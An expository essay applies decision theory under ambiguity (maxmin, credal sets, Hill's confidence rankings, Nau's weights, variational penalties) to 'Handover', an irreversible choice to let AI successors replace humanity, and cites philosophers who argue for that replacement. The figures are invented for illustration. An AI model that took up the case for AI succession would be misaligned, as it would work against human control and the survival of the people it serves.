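# Confidence-ranked credal sets and the problem of extreme priors in judging AI succession

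## How one extreme probability can decide whether to hand the future to AI

AI succession is the idea that artificial intelligence systems might take over from humanity, controlling most of the resources, making the large decisions, and carrying on after humans had dwindled or died out. This report calls such systems AI successors and the choice to let them replace humanity Handover. A society might try Handover partially or temporarily, but below the word usually refers to the harder case, in which nobody can reverse the choice.

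Some philosophers have welcomed the prospect. In *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017), Shiller argued that humanity should engineer its own extinction once it can design artificial creatures whose lives go significantly better than human lives. He starts from the principle that people should greatly improve the well-being of those who come later if they can do so with comparatively little sacrifice, even if this changes who those later beings are. Land, energy and raw materials are finite, and what now sustains humans could sustain better-off artificial beings instead. Shiller imagined humanity shrinking over generations in relative comfort, without violence, and he left open whether replacement is a duty or only "the good and decent thing" to do. Danaher's *Why we should create artificial offspring* makes the milder case that creating such beings could give present human lives more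 meaning, partly because human-like lives would continue after people now living have died.

The opposing fear is that AI successors would build a civilisation far beyond today's in science and wealth, with no conscious being in it to benefit. Even conscious successors could fail to be worth having, if their lives were miserable or empty or if they spent the future on aims with no value. Shiller's argument rules out both problems by assuming that people will be able to build artificial minds that match natural ones in every morally relevant respect, including consciousness, and that it will be comparatively easy to leave out human vices such as cruelty. He concedes that artificial consciousness is perhaps the most controversial of these assumptions and does not try to defend it properly. His conclusion therefore depends on the assumptions being true, and anyone deciding on Handover would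 need some view of how likely that is.

### When a single probability is too precise

Bayesianism, the standard account of rational belief, represents that view as one probability function, which assigns each possibility a number between 0 and 1 in line with the laws of probability. A prior is the probability function someone holds before further evidence comes in. To decide, she takes each option, multiplies the worth of each possible outcome (its utility) by its probability, and adds up the products. She then chooses the option with the highest total, or expected utility.

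The best-known challenge to this account comes from Ellsberg's *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961). *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1986) retells it with two urns, each holding 100 balls, some red and some black. The subject knows that urn A has 50 of each colour, but she doesn't know how many of each are in urn B. She can bet on either colour from either urn, and she wins $100 if a ball of that colour is drawn. People tend to be indifferent between the colours within an urn, but they prefer betting on urn A to betting on urn B, whichever colour they bet on.

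No single prior fits those choices. Someone who would rather bet on black from urn A than on black from urn B must give black from B a probability below one half. If they have the same preference for red, they must also give red from B a probability below one half, so their two probabilities for urn B add up to less than 1. Ellsberg described this behaviour as "deliberate and orderly", not confused, and held that many reasonable people have no wish to choose otherwise.

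Urn B involves ambiguity, or uncertainty about which probabilities are right, and urn A does not. Ambiguity also arises in medicine. Hill (2018), in *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Decision Making*, compares two patients who each have, in the doctor's best judgement, a two-thirds probability of a certain disease. The first patient's tests all agree, while the second's contradict each other. A Bayesian doctor must recommend the same invasive treatment to both. Hill asks whether it would be unreasonable to be more cautious with the second patient. Whether AI successors would have conscious and worthwhile lives looks much more like the second patient's case than the first's.

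A natural response is to let a person hold several priors at once. A credal set is a set of priors that together represent beliefs too vague for a single prior to capture. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* compares a credal set to a committee. Each probability function is one member's opinion, and the whole committee represents what the person believes. Bayesianism is the special case in which the committee has one member.

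A committee needs a way to reach decisions. Gilboa and Schmeidler supplied what Hill (2018), in *Decision under Uncertainty*, counts among the earliest such rules in economics, maxmin expected utility, or maxmin for short. Write C for the credal set, s for a possible state of the world, f for an option, and u for utility. The value of the option is

V(f) = min over p in C of Σₛ p(s) · u(f(s)).

An agent following this rule calculates each option's expected utility under every prior in the set, then chooses the option whose lowest expected utility is highest.

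The maxmin rule handles Ellsberg's urns easily. Suppose a winning bet is worth 1, a losing bet is worth 0, and the priors for black from urn B run from 0.3 to 0.7, the range Hill uses. A bet on black from urn B is then worth 0.3. A bet on red from urn B is also worth 0.3, because its worst case is the prior that gives black 0.7. A bet on either colour from urn A is worth 0.5. There are other rules for credal sets, some less cautious, but a single pessimistic prior has the plainest effect under maxmin.

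### A worked example

The figures below are invented for illustration and are not estimates. Gilboa and Schmeidler wrote about acts and lotteries in general, and applying their rule to AI successors is an extension of their work.

Suppose that keeping human control is certain to be worth 60, while Handover is worth 100 if the successors turn out to be valuable and 0 if they do not. For a person who gives "valuable" the probability p, Handover has an expected value of 100p, so the two options break even at p = 0.6. If the best estimate of p is 0.8, Handover has an expected value of 80, and a Bayesian with that prior hands over.

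The person might admit some vagueness by adding priors of 0.75 and 0.85. Handover's lowest expected utility then falls only slightly, to 75, which is still well above 60. Then someone persuades her to add a fringe prior, one at the edge of the credal set that few informed people hold, on which the chance of valuable successors is 0.01. Handover's lowest expected utility drops to 1.

| Priors in the credal set for "successors are valuable" | Lowest expected utility of Handover | Maxmin choice |
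|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 80 | Handover |
| 0.75, 0.8, 0.85 | 75 | Handover |
| 0.75, 0.8, 0.85 and 0.01 | 1 | Keep human control |
| A thousand priors from 0.75 to 0.85, and 0.01 | 1 | Keep human control |
| 0.75, 0.8, 0.85 and 0.59 | 59 | Keep human control |
| 0.75, 0.8, 0.85 and 0.99 | 75 | Handover |

The row with 0.59 shows that a prior need not be extreme to change the choice, since any prior under 0.6 will do so. An extreme prior lets human control win even when it is worth far less. With 0.59 in the set, Handover would still win if human control were worth 58. With 0.01 in the set, human control wins even if it is worth only 2. Choosing a human future that is expected to be nearly worthless, when almost everyone on the committee thinks the successors' future would be splendid, is hard to accept as prudence.

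### Why the crowd near 0.8 makes no difference

To find the minimum expected utility of Handover across the set, it is enough to check the extreme points, the priors that do not lie between any two others. Suppose a prior p lies between two others, q and r, so that p = λq + (1 − λ)r for some λ strictly between 0 and 1. Because expected utility is linear in the probabilities, the expected utility of Handover under p is the same mixture of its expected utilities under q and r. It therefore cannot be lower than the smaller of those two, so p is never needed to find the minimum.

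In the example, each prior comes down to one number, and filling in the gaps between the numbers turns the set into an interval. Gilboa and Schmeidler's own sets have no such gaps because they are convex, which means that every mixture of two members is also a member. The value of Handover depends only on the lower end of the interval, so adding more priors inside the interval doesn't change it.

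If 99 members of a committee of 100 say 0.8 and one says 0.01, the plain average is 0.7921, which puts Handover at about 79, but maxmin puts it at 1. Maxmin gives the same result whether the one dissenter is a crank disagreeing with every specialist in the field or the only member who has thought the matter through. The formula includes the set C but no term for how many people hold each probability, or for their expertise or evidence.

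Adding a prior to the set can lower an option's minimum or leave it unchanged, but can never raise it, so the prior of 0.99 in the last row of the table has no effect. An enthusiast about AI successors who joins the committee has no influence on the value of Handover, while a sufficiently pessimistic sceptic determines it.

Maxmin can favour either option. It favours human control in the example because human control has a value of 60 there under every prior. Suppose instead that the committee gains a member who agrees with the majority about successors but thinks that human control is almost certain to end in ruin, and gives it an expected utility of 0.5. The lowest value of human control is now 0.5 and that of Handover is still 1, so maxmin recommends Handover. Two fringe members have set these lowest values, and the recommendation depends on which of them is slightly less pessimistic.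 The problem is that extreme priors can decide the choice, whichever option they favour. In a debate about succession, though, people are likely to treat the familiar human future as the safe option, and then the sceptic about AI successors decides.

That sceptic also has more than one way in. Successors are valuable, on the account above, only if they are conscious and also have good lives and aims. The probability of both is

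P(valuable) = P(conscious) × P(good lives and aims, given consciousness),

and a product of two probabilities can be no larger than either factor. The best estimate of 0.8 might come from 0.9 for consciousness and about 0.89 for the rest. A philosopher who gives machine consciousness 0.01 brings the product down to 0.01 or less, however benign she expects conscious machines to be. Someone else may be certain that the machines would be conscious and give good lives and aims 0.01, and the product is again 0.01. The two may agree about nothing, and either of them is enough.

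Milder doubts combine in the same way. A person who gives each condition 0.75 ends with about 0.56, which is below break-even. The deciding prior may even be one that no one holds. Suppose one panel puts the probability of consciousness between 0.7 and 0.95, a second puts the probability of good lives and aims between 0.8 and 0.95, and the two questions are independent. Gilboa and Schmeidler define the product of two sets of priors by pairing every member of one with every member of the other and then adding the mixtures. The combined set therefore includes 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56, even if no member of either panel believes both figures, and Handover loses to human control by 56 to 60.

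### Must the fringe prior be in the set?

Defenders of maxmin can reasonably reply that nobody had to admit 0.01 in the first place. In the standard urn version of the objection, a person knows nothing about an urn and so admits every probability of black from 0 to 1. Maxmin then ranks a bet on black from that urn below a bet on black from an urn with 1 black ball and 99 white ones. Hill agrees that such caution seems extreme, but he points out that the objection assumes both that the set represents the person's beliefs and that those beliefs must match the available information exactly. Bayesians do not hold themselves to the second assumption, since a Bayesian who knows nothing about the urn still settles on a precise probability. It is therefore unclear why a person with a credal set may not narrow it. If she narrows it to between 0.4 and 0.6, maxmin values the bet on the unknown urn at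 0.4, compared with 0.01 for the urn with one black ball.

Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem supports this reply because it begins with preferences, placing conditions on how a person ranks options. Some are familiar, such as that the ranking is complete and transitive, but two are distinctive. Certainty-independence requires that a preference between two options survive when both are mixed, in the same proportions, with a third option whose result does not depend on the state of the world. Uncertainty aversion requires that someone who is indifferent between two options like a mixture of them at least as much as either. In urn B, for example, she might like the mixture more because letting a fair coin choose the colour she bets on makes her chance of winning exactly one half, whatever the urn contains. The theorem is that a person's preferences meet all the conditions if and only if the maxmin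 formula represents them with some utility function and some closed, convex set of priors. This set is unique unless she is indifferent between all options.

So the set depends on her preferences, and it does not include a prior merely because somebody holds it. If she would choose any sure outcome worth more than 70 over Handover, and Handover over any worth less, then the lowest prior in her set is 0.7. To have 0.01 in her set, she would have to choose a sure outcome worth 2 over Handover. Few people would, so few have that fringe prior in their sets.

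Gajdos, Hayashi and colleagues (2008) make the same point in *Attitude toward imprecise information*. Some readers take the set in Gilboa and Schmeidler's model to contain every distribution compatible with what the person knows. Gajdos and colleagues argue that nothing in the model supports that reading, because the model doesn't include the person's information. Their own model does include it. The person's information leaves open a set of probabilities, and her preferences determine which part of that set she uses. She is an ordinary expected-utility maximiser if she selects a single prior, and extremely pessimistic if she keeps the whole set.

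How much this helps depends on how she selects. Gajdos and colleagues also work out a special version in which she shrinks the set towards its mean value, but this does not solve the problem in the Handover example. If the information leaves open every probability from 0.01 to 0.85, and there are only two possibilities, valuable or not, the mean value is the midpoint, 0.43. Handover is then worth at most 43, even to someone with no aversion to imprecision, so she keeps human control. The midpoint depends only on the endpoints, so the extreme prior lowers it and the many priors near 0.8 do not raise it. The selection has to exclude the extreme prior in some other way.

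Statisticians have faced a version of this problem. Giacomini, Kitagawa and Uhlig (2019) object that one existing method uses a huge set of priors, which may include unrealistic ones, such as a prior that gives an extreme scenario a probability of one. They propose a refined set instead. This is sensible, but someone still has to decide how to refine the set.

Appealing to preferences is of limited help here. Nehring (2016) holds that a representation theorem should be used to redescribe a class of behaviours compactly, and that it does not explain them. The set redescribes the preference of a person who already knows whether she prefers Handover to human control. Someone who is still deciding can learn from the theorem that a suitable set will exist once her preferences satisfy its axioms, but not whether that set should include 0.01.

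Hill also worries that a credal set does not show why a prior was left out. Under maxmin, if two people have the same utility function, one is more averse to uncertainty than the other exactly when her set contains the other's. A person whose set stops at 0.7 may have grounds for thinking that 0.01 is wrong, or she may be more willing to accept the risk that it is right. This hardly matters for a private bet, but in public decisions one group commonly supplies the facts and another the values. If the public asked experts for their credal set on AI successors, the answer would reflect the experts' tolerance for uncertainty as well as their beliefs.

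She could try to avoid all this by using smaller choices to find the lower end of her set. Under maxmin, as in standard theory, a person's relative willingness to bet on different events does not depend on how much is at stake. In principle, she could therefore consider dollar bets on whether artificial minds will turn out to be conscious and decent, if anyone could ever settle such bets, and apply the result to Handover. But she must then either ignore the fringe prior in both the dollar bets and the decision about the whole human future, or let it govern both. Hill objects that single credal sets make confidence all-or-nothing in this way. He proposes a confidence ranking, a nested family of credal sets in which the wider ones come into use only as the stakes rise.

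## The case for using wider sets only when more is at stake

The earliest ranking of priors that Hill knows of is in Gärdenfors and Sahlin's 1982 paper, *Unreliable probabilities, risk taking, and decision making*. The paper gives each prior a degree of epistemic reliability, which measures how far an agent can rely on that prior. The agent picks a reliability threshold, drops every prior below it, and applies maxmin to the rest.

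Dropping a prior is also risky, because it might be the correct one. Gärdenfors and Sahlin called this epistemic risk. An agent can reduce this risk by lowering the threshold for keeping a prior, but avoiding almost all of it means keeping nearly every prior.

In the Handover example, suppose we assign invented reliability scores of 0.9 to the prior of 0.8, 0.6 to the priors of 0.65 and 0.95, and 0.1 to the fringe prior of 0.01. With a reliability threshold of 0.5, the fringe prior drops out, and Handover's lowest expected utility is 65, which beats human control at 60. With a threshold of 0.05, the fringe prior stays in and Handover's lowest expected utility is 1, so human control wins. The number of people who hold the fringe prior still makes no difference, but its low reliability now excludes it if the threshold is high enough.

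Lowering the threshold never removes priors from the set, so the possible thresholds produce a series of sets, each contained in the next. This doesn't settle where the threshold should be, and Hill points out that Gärdenfors and Sahlin had no formal model of how it depends on the decision. An agent who used the same threshold for every decision would again have a single credal set.

### A governor who changes his mind

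Hill (2013) gives that account in *Confidence and decision* and motivates it with the example of a regional governor who must decide whether to permit a factory. Its gases would damage the district's maize if they reached the fields. The meteorologists he consults disagree somewhat about how likely this is, but he takes "at most 1 in 100,000" as a fair summary of their opinions, so he grants permission. The project then falls through, and the governor receives a proposal to grow genetically modified maize on the same land. Its benefits and its main danger, cross-pollination with ordinary maize, are both a thousand times larger than the factory's. The experts guarantee that the pollen is exactly as likely to reach the fields as the gases were, because both depend on the same weather.

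If the governor uses 1 in 100,000 again, he has to approve again, which makes him uncomfortable. On Hill's reading, his beliefs have not changed, though he may seem to be adjusting them to suit the decision, which standard decision theory forbids. He was confident enough in the estimate to risk a few bad harvests on it, but not permanent contamination. The principle behind his behaviour is that the higher the stakes, the more confidence a probability judgement needs before it may play a role in the decision. Similarly, an investor might put money into a company with a controversial new vaccine and still refuse to let his daughter take it.

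### The confidence ranking

The sets in Hill's confidence ranking are closed and convex, and one of any two contains the other. A closed set includes its boundary, so some prior in the set attains the minimum.

Each set corresponds to a level of confidence. A person holds a probability judgement at that level if the judgement is true of every prior in the set. Wider sets include more priors that might contradict a judgement, so fewer judgements are true of every prior in them. The judgements that are still true in the wider sets are the ones she holds most confidently. Hill (2022) uses the same representation.

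Hill gives the example of a reactor part that may fail under extreme conditions. The data give a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.0002 to 0.0005 for the probability of failure, and a 99 per cent interval of 0.00005 to 0.00065. An engineer who relies on these data alone can treat the two intervals as two sets in her ranking. Both intervals lie entirely at or below 0.00065, but only the narrower one lies entirely at or above 0.0002, so she is more confident that the probability is at most 0.00065 than that it is at least 0.0002.

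The ranking also gives the committee of priors a hierarchy. Hill imagines leading scientists at the centre, surrounded by all full professors, then all active researchers, then the entire scientific community. The community holds a judgement with high confidence if everybody agrees on it, and with limited confidence if only the leading scientists do. A lone dissenter at the edge can therefore lower confidence in a judgement without removing the judgement, whereas in a single credal set the same dissenter would remove it.

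Sets in a ranking need not widen equally on every question. Hill compares two urns of black and white balls. Someone has drawn a ball from one of them a million times, replacing it each time, and half the draws were black. Nobody has drawn from the other. A person's best estimate for black might be one half in both cases. But in a wide set, she can keep that estimate for the sampled urn, while her range for the unsampled urn might be a quarter to three quarters. High stakes then reduce the value of a bet on the unsampled urn but not of a bet on the sampled one. So under this model, high stakes call for more caution only when the beliefs behind a decision are shaky.

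The mathematics also depends on whether a ranking is centred and whether it is continuous. A ranking is centred if one of its sets contains only one prior, which is the person's best estimate. Hill treats centring as optional because some people may have no single best estimate. A ranking is continuous if its sets widen without jumps. For example, the range for a probability cannot go from 0.3 to 0.7 at one confidence level straight to 0.1 to 0.9 at the next.

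A confidence ranking is purely ordinal, placing priors in order without attaching a number to the confidence itself. Anyone who has reliability scores like Gärdenfors and Sahlin's can turn them into a confidence ranking by keeping only the order, which Hill notes was all Gärdenfors and Sahlin needed. A ranking is also easier to obtain from an expert. She can say whether she is more confident that one event has a probability above 0.5 than that another has a probability below 0.3, without having to decide that her confidence is 0.7 in the first case and 0.6 in the second. Global Network for Advanced Management (2017), in an article based on an interview with Hill, presents the model as a way to use what the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change reports about uncertainty.

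### From stakes to a set of priors

The cautiousness function, which Hill calls the cautiousness coefficient, assigns each level of stakes a set from the ranking to use in decisions. Higher stakes never lead to a narrower set. Every set in the ranking is assigned to some level of stakes, because a set that was never used would have no effect on anyone's behaviour.

Write D for the cautiousness function and σ(f) for the stakes of an option f. The value of the option is

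V(f) = min over p in D(σ(f)) of Σₛ p(s) · u(f(s)), where σ(f) = −u(worst outcome of f).

Because of the minus sign, the stakes rise as the worst outcome gets worse. To evaluate an option, a person finds its worst outcome, ignoring states she treats as impossible, and calculates the stakes from it. She then looks up the set that D assigns to those stakes and applies maxmin as before, using D(σ(f)) instead of the fixed set C.

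Because stakes are assigned to each option separately, a person may evaluate two options in the same choice with different sets. The person still cannot prefer an option that is worse in every state. If g is at least as good as f in every state, then g's worst outcome is no worse than f's, so g's stakes are no higher and its set is no wider. Every prior in g's set gives g at least as much expected utility as f. Since f's set contains all those priors and perhaps more, f's lowest expected utility cannot exceed g's.

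Hill chose maxmin and his measure of stakes to have one concrete model to study, but neither is essential. He says his main aim is to promote the whole family. He also mentions measuring stakes by the gap between an option's best and worst outcomes, or by the worst outcome of any option on offer.

### The urn of a million balls

Hill turns the governor's two projects into bets on an urn that contains a million balls, each red or blue. The governor is certain that at least 990,000 balls are blue and at least one is red. His advisers are experts on urns, and although they could not count the balls in this one, they estimate that at most ten are red. In the larger bet, he wins $10 million if a ball drawn from the urn is blue and loses $1 billion if it is red. The smaller bet has the same odds, with every payoff divided by a thousand.

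| Bet | If blue | If red | Lowest value using only what he knows for certain | Lowest value using the advisers' estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | +$10 million | −$1,000 million | −$100,000 | +$9,989,900 |
| Small | +$10,000 | −$1 million | −$100 | +$9,989.90 |

The governor knows for certain only that the probability of red is at most 0.01, while his advisers estimate it at 0.00001 or less. (The paper does not give the value of the large bet on the advisers' estimate, but the same arithmetic yields it.) Suppose the governor refuses the large bet and accepts the small one. Maxmin cannot produce both choices, because refusing the large bet requires a worst-case probability of red above 10/1010, about 0.0099, and accepting the small bet requires one below it. With a confidence ranking, he can make both choices by using the wide set, which goes up to 0.01, when he could lose a billion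 dollars, and the narrow set, which stops at 0.00001, when he could lose a million.

The governor's choices could also be explained by an aversion to financial risk, since losing a billion dollars could be more than a thousand times as bad as losing a million. Hill rules this out by assuming that the governor's utility is linear in money, and he adds that the payoffs can be read as units of utility instead. Under any single prior, dividing every utility by a thousand also divides the expected utility by a thousand, so it cannot turn a bad bet into a good one. Under either reading, then, no Bayesian could refuse the large bet and accept the small one. But stating the bets in units of utility makes the example somewhat less persuasive, because few people have firm intuitions about such bets. Anyone who sympathises with the governor only when the losses are in dollars has no reason yet to give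 up a single prior.

### What replaces certainty-independence

The governor's choices violate Gilboa and Schmeidler's certainty-independence axiom, under which mixing two options with the same certain outcome, in the same proportion, doesn't change which is preferred. With linear utility, the small bet is equivalent to one part of the large bet mixed with 999 parts of a certain zero. Mixing zero with zero still gives zero, so if the governor prefers zero to the large bet, he must also prefer zero to the small one.

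Hill replaces it with S-independence, where the S is for stakes. Mixing an option with a certain outcome better than its worst one improves the worst outcome and so lowers the stakes. If the option was at least as good as some sure thing before, it must still be at least as good after both are mixed in the same way. Mixing with a certain outcome worse than the option's worst one raises the stakes, and if the option was no better than a sure thing before, it must still be no better after both are mixed. The formula satisfies S-independence because lowering the stakes narrows the set or leaves it unchanged, so the minimum over the set rises or stays the same.

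Suppose a person must either accept a certain loss of $250 or take a bet that costs her $1,000 if some event happens and nothing if it doesn't. If she takes the bet, both certainty-independence and S-independence require her to take it again when every figure is a twentieth of the size, risking $50 to avoid a certain loss of $12.50. If she prefers the certain loss of $250, certainty-independence requires her to prefer the certain loss of $12.50 too, but S-independence lets her gamble when she can lose only $50.

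Hill adjusts Gilboa and Schmeidler's uncertainty aversion in a similar way. Suppose one bet wins $400 if an event occurs and loses $100 otherwise, and another wins $50 if the same event occurs and loses $25 otherwise. A mixture of three parts of the larger bet and one part of the smaller wins $312.50 or loses $81.25. Under the standard axiom, someone who is indifferent between the original bets must like the mixture at least as much as either. But the usual reason for liking a mixture is that one bet does well where the other does badly, and these two win and lose together. Hill's revised axiom applies only to options with equally bad worst outcomes, and it compares their mixture with them at that same level of stakes.

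The theorem is that a person's preferences satisfy S-independence and the other conditions if and only if the formula represents them for some utility function, continuous confidence ranking and cautiousness function. The ranking is unique, and so is the cautiousness function once the scale and zero point of utility are fixed. A further axiom, which requires ordinary expected-utility behaviour when the stakes are low enough, holds exactly when the ranking is centred. Restoring certainty-independence in place of S-independence reduces the model to ordinary maxmin.

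Nehring's caution about representation theorems applies here too, and the theorem does not show that anyone ought to choose in the way it describes.

### Why choose like this?

Hill derives his principle from a more general one, that the tools for a task should suit the task. A medium-sized hammer is enough to break up a bookcase, but knocking down a dividing wall takes a big hammer, and demolishing a building takes a wrecking ball. Beliefs are among the tools a person uses to decide. Demanding great confidence in them before making a trivial choice would be pedantic, and staking many lives on a hunch would be irresponsible if one could avoid it. Hill connects this sense of proportion with Aristotle's view that virtue is a mean between extremes.

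Bayesians can accept much of this. They also think important decisions call for better evidence, because information that might prevent a mistake is worth more when the mistake would do more harm. The governor should perhaps hire more meteorologists before he approves the modified maize. The two accounts differ when no more evidence is available and he has to choose anyway. A Bayesian then acts on the best estimate, whereas Hill's governor sets aside the estimates in which he has too little confidence and relies on the less informative judgements that remain. The analogy with hammers makes this look reasonable, but it does not show that he should respond to limited evidence by assuming the worst of the remaining priors.

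The model also has an advantage over ordinary maxmin. Hill returns to the urn about which a person knows nothing. If she uses the full range of probabilities from 0 to 1 for a $1 billion bet, she must also use it for a $1 bet under maxmin. With a confidence ranking, she can keep the full range for the billion-dollar bet and use a narrower set, even a single prior, for the one-dollar bet. This lets her be less cautious in small decisions but leaves open how cautious she should be in large ones.

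Another worry is that a person whose betting odds change with the stakes will be easy to exploit. The traditional Dutch book argument holds that anyone whose betting prices break the laws of probability will accept some combination of bets that loses money whatever happens. Hill replies that the argument needs two assumptions that rationality does not require. One is that the highest price at which someone would buy a bet equals the lowest price at which she would sell it. If an urn holds 100 balls, at least 10 of them black and at least 20 white, she might pay up to $100,000 for a bet that returns $1 million if the next ball is black, but refuse to sell the same bet for less than $800,000. At prices in between, she would neither buy nor sell.

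The other assumption is that her odds are the same at all stakes. She may well pay much more than 10 cents for a bet on black from that urn when it returns only $1. Hill allows this and requires only that she also accept at lower stakes any rate she accepts at high stakes. He combines this requirement with two conditions from the theory of imprecise probabilities. She must be willing to pay at least the smallest amount a gamble could return. If she would buy two gambles separately at given stakes, she must also be willing to buy them as a package at a matching price. Her prices satisfy all three conditions if and only if they come from a confidence ranking and a cautiousness function.

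Such a person never accepts a sure loss. Because the sets are nested, at least one prior p belongs to all of them. The most she will pay for a gamble is its lowest expected value over whichever set she is using, and this cannot exceed its expected value under p. So every gamble she buys has an expected gain of zero or more under p, however high or low the stakes. The expected gain of a combination of these gambles is the sum of their expected gains, so it is also zero or more. A combination that lost money in every state would have a negative expected gain under p, so she would never buy one. The same reasoning applies in reverse to gambles she sells.

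Suppose her range for black is 0.4 to 0.5 at small stakes and 0.1 to 0.8 at large ones, with 0.45 as her best estimate. A trader could guarantee a profit only by selling her bets on black at a higher rate than he pays to buy them back, but she never buys above 0.45 or sells below it. Hill's proof measures a gamble's stakes by its largest possible gain or loss, whereas the 2013 model uses its worst outcome. This difference doesn't affect the step that rules out a sure loss, which requires only that all the sets have a prior in common.

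The result only defends the model against a charge of incoherence. A person could avoid every sure loss by refusing all bets, but that would be foolishly timid. Bayesians also have objections to non-Bayesian rules based on sequences of choices, though Hill considers these less serious than Bayesianism's own trouble with severe uncertainty. His claim about moving from a single credal set to a ranking is narrower and easier to defend. Someone who already accepts a credal set, and with it the gap between buying and selling prices, only has to give up the assumption that her odds never vary with the stakes.

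### A ranking for AI successors

Hill's cases involve crops, patients and reactors, so applying his model to Handover extends his work, and the figures are again invented. Suppose a person's best estimate of the probability of valuable successors is still 0.8, and she is fairly confident that the probability lies between 0.65 and 0.95. Her widest set runs from 0.01 to 0.99 and includes the fringe prior. Human control is still worth 60 whichever set she uses.

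| Set of priors for "successors are valuable" | Lowest expected utility of Handover | Highest expected utility of Handover | Maxmin choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 only | 80 | 80 | Handover |
| 0.65 to 0.95 | 65 | 95 | Handover |
| 0.01 to 0.99 | 1 | 99 | Keep human control |

Every prior from 0.65 to 0.95 is above the break-even point of 0.6, so she believes with more than minimal confidence that Handover is better in expectation. Her confidence is below the highest level in her ranking because the outermost set includes priors below 0.6.

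She can now rely on a probability of 0.8 when betting a dollar on AI successors without relying on it when the whole human future is at stake. But she can now infer little about the large choice from her small ones, because S-independence preserves the inference in only one direction. If she prefers 60 cents to a bet that pays a dollar only if successors prove valuable, she must also keep human control. If she prefers the bet, she may still accept or reject Handover.

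Her answer depends on the decision rule as well as the set. If options are compared only by their highest expected utility, Handover wins on all three sets. The Hurwicz rule, a compromise, uses a weighted average of the lowest and highest expected utilities. With equal weights, Handover scores 50 on the outermost set, and human control wins. If the weight on the lowest value falls below about 0.4, Handover wins even on that set.

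She could instead require unanimity, preferring one option to another only if every prior in the set favours it. *Incomplete preferences and confidence* (Hill 2016) develops a theory in which a person's preference is indeterminate exactly when her confidence in the relevant beliefs does not match the stakes. On the outermost set, the 0.99 prior favours Handover and the 0.01 prior favours human control, so under unanimity she has no preference between them. The fringe prior blocks a preference for Handover without producing one for human control, so she would still need some way to choose.

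The three sets are best read as samples from a continuous ranking, because under Hill's theorem the sets' lower bound cannot jump from 0.65 to 0.01. As the sets widen, Handover's lowest expected utility falls gradually from 80 to 1, and maxmin favors human control once a set extends below 0.6, well before any set reaches 0.01.

Whether she should hand over then depends on how wide a set she ought to use, which the axioms do not determine. A cautiousness function may assign Handover the single prior 0.8, as long as it also assigns that prior to every option with a better worst outcome and uses the wider sets for even worse outcomes. It may also assign Handover the full set of priors from 0.01 to 0.99.

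## The case for weighting priors instead of admitting or excluding them

Whichever set a person uses for Handover, priors inside the set get full weight and those outside get none. In the example of Gärdenfors and Sahlin's rule, the fringe prior of 0.01 had a reliability score of 0.1. A threshold of 0.10 keeps that prior and puts Handover at 1, while a threshold of 0.11 drops it and puts Handover at 65. The person has equally little confidence in the fringe prior in both cases, so it seems odd that such a small change in the threshold should take that prior from determining Handover's value to having no effect on it.

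The obvious alternative is to give a poorly regarded prior a small weight. Several decision theorists have proposed attaching a numerical "second-order" weight to each prior. Their models concern decisions in general, so applying them to Handover extends their work. The weights in the examples are invented.

### Bets of limited size

Someone who says that an event has a probability between 0.6 and 0.8 would presumably be more confident that it lies between 0.55 and 0.85, and less confident that it lies between 0.65 and 0.75. In *Decision Analysis with Indeterminate or Incoherent Probabilities*, Nau (1989) therefore attached a confidence weight between 0 and 1 to each lower or upper bound instead of relying on a single interval.

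The weight can be interpreted as the share of a fixed stake that a person is willing to risk on a bet. If she gives an event a probability of at least p with confidence c, she will buy tickets at price p that each pay 1 if the event happens, until she could lose a fraction c of her stake. Nau (1992), in *Indeterminate Probabilities on Finite Sets*, derives such weighted probabilities from preference axioms that weaken transitivity and do not require her to have a preference between every two options. De Finetti's betting account of probability assumes that a person who accepts a bet will accept any multiple of it. Nau assumes only that she will accept averages of bets she already accepts, so she can risk more at cautious odds than at bold ones.

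For Handover, imagine tickets that pay 1 if AI successors prove valuable. Suppose she would risk a tenth of her stake at a price of 0.75, half of it at 0.65, and all of it at 0.01. Nau's method scores each prior by how much an opponent who held it could expect to win from her. If the opponent's probability is π, a lower bound p with weight c gives that prior the score

R(π) = 1 − (c/p) · max(0, p − π),

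and the prior's final score is the lowest that any of her bounds gives it. An opponent at 0.8 expects to win nothing from her, so 0.8 scores 1. An opponent at 0.6 would sell her tickets at 0.65 and expect to win about 4 per cent of her stake, so 0.6 scores 0.96. An opponent at 0.01 would make the same trade and expect to win 49 per cent, so 0.01 scores 0.51.

Each option's distance is then the gap between 1 and the best score among the priors that favour it. Handover is at distance 0, because 0.8 favours it. Human control does at least as well as Handover only on priors of 0.6 or less, and the best-scoring of these is 0.6, so human control is at distance 0.04. The fringe prior affects neither number. If she stretches her beliefs by less than 0.04, only Handover remains. If she stretches them further, both remain, and Nau offers no universal rule for choosing between them. He thinks any mathematical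 method of forcing a unique answer from indeterminate beliefs would be arbitrary.

Nau also proposes combining experts by averaging their scores for each prior. Suppose 99 experts would make the bets above, and one dissenter would risk her whole stake on the claim that the probability is at most 0.05. After averaging, Handover is at distance 0.007 and human control at 0.044, so Handover still comes first. Under maxmin, the dissenter alone would have determined the choice.

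### A penalty on each prior

A person who must choose may want a rule that gives every option a value. Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini (2006), in *Ambiguity aversion, robustness, and the variational representation of preferences*, keep the minimum from maxmin but add a penalty c(p) to the expected utility under each prior:

V(f) = min over p of [Σₛ p(s) · u(f(s)) + c(p)].

(This c is unrelated to Nau's confidence weight.) Each option is judged by the prior p that gives the lowest total of expected utility plus the penalty c(p). Adding the same amount to every penalty changes no choice, so the best-regarded prior's penalty can be set to 0. Ordinary maxmin is the special case in which every prior in the credal set has a penalty of 0 and every other prior has an infinite one.

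Suppose the prior of 0.8 has no penalty. Human control is worth 60 under every prior, so its value is still 60. Handover is worth 80 under the prior of 0.8 and 1 + c(0.01) under the fringe prior. The fringe prior therefore stops blocking Handover once the penalty c(0.01) reaches 59, where the two options tie. That penalty is nearly as large as the whole value of the human future in the example.

Less extreme priors need penalties too. A prior that gives valuable successors a probability p below 0.6 blocks Handover unless its penalty is at least 60 − 100p. The minimum penalty is 1 when p is 0.59, 10 when p is 0.5 and 30 when p is 0.3. Someone who focuses on the fringe prior could easily set these smaller penalties too low.

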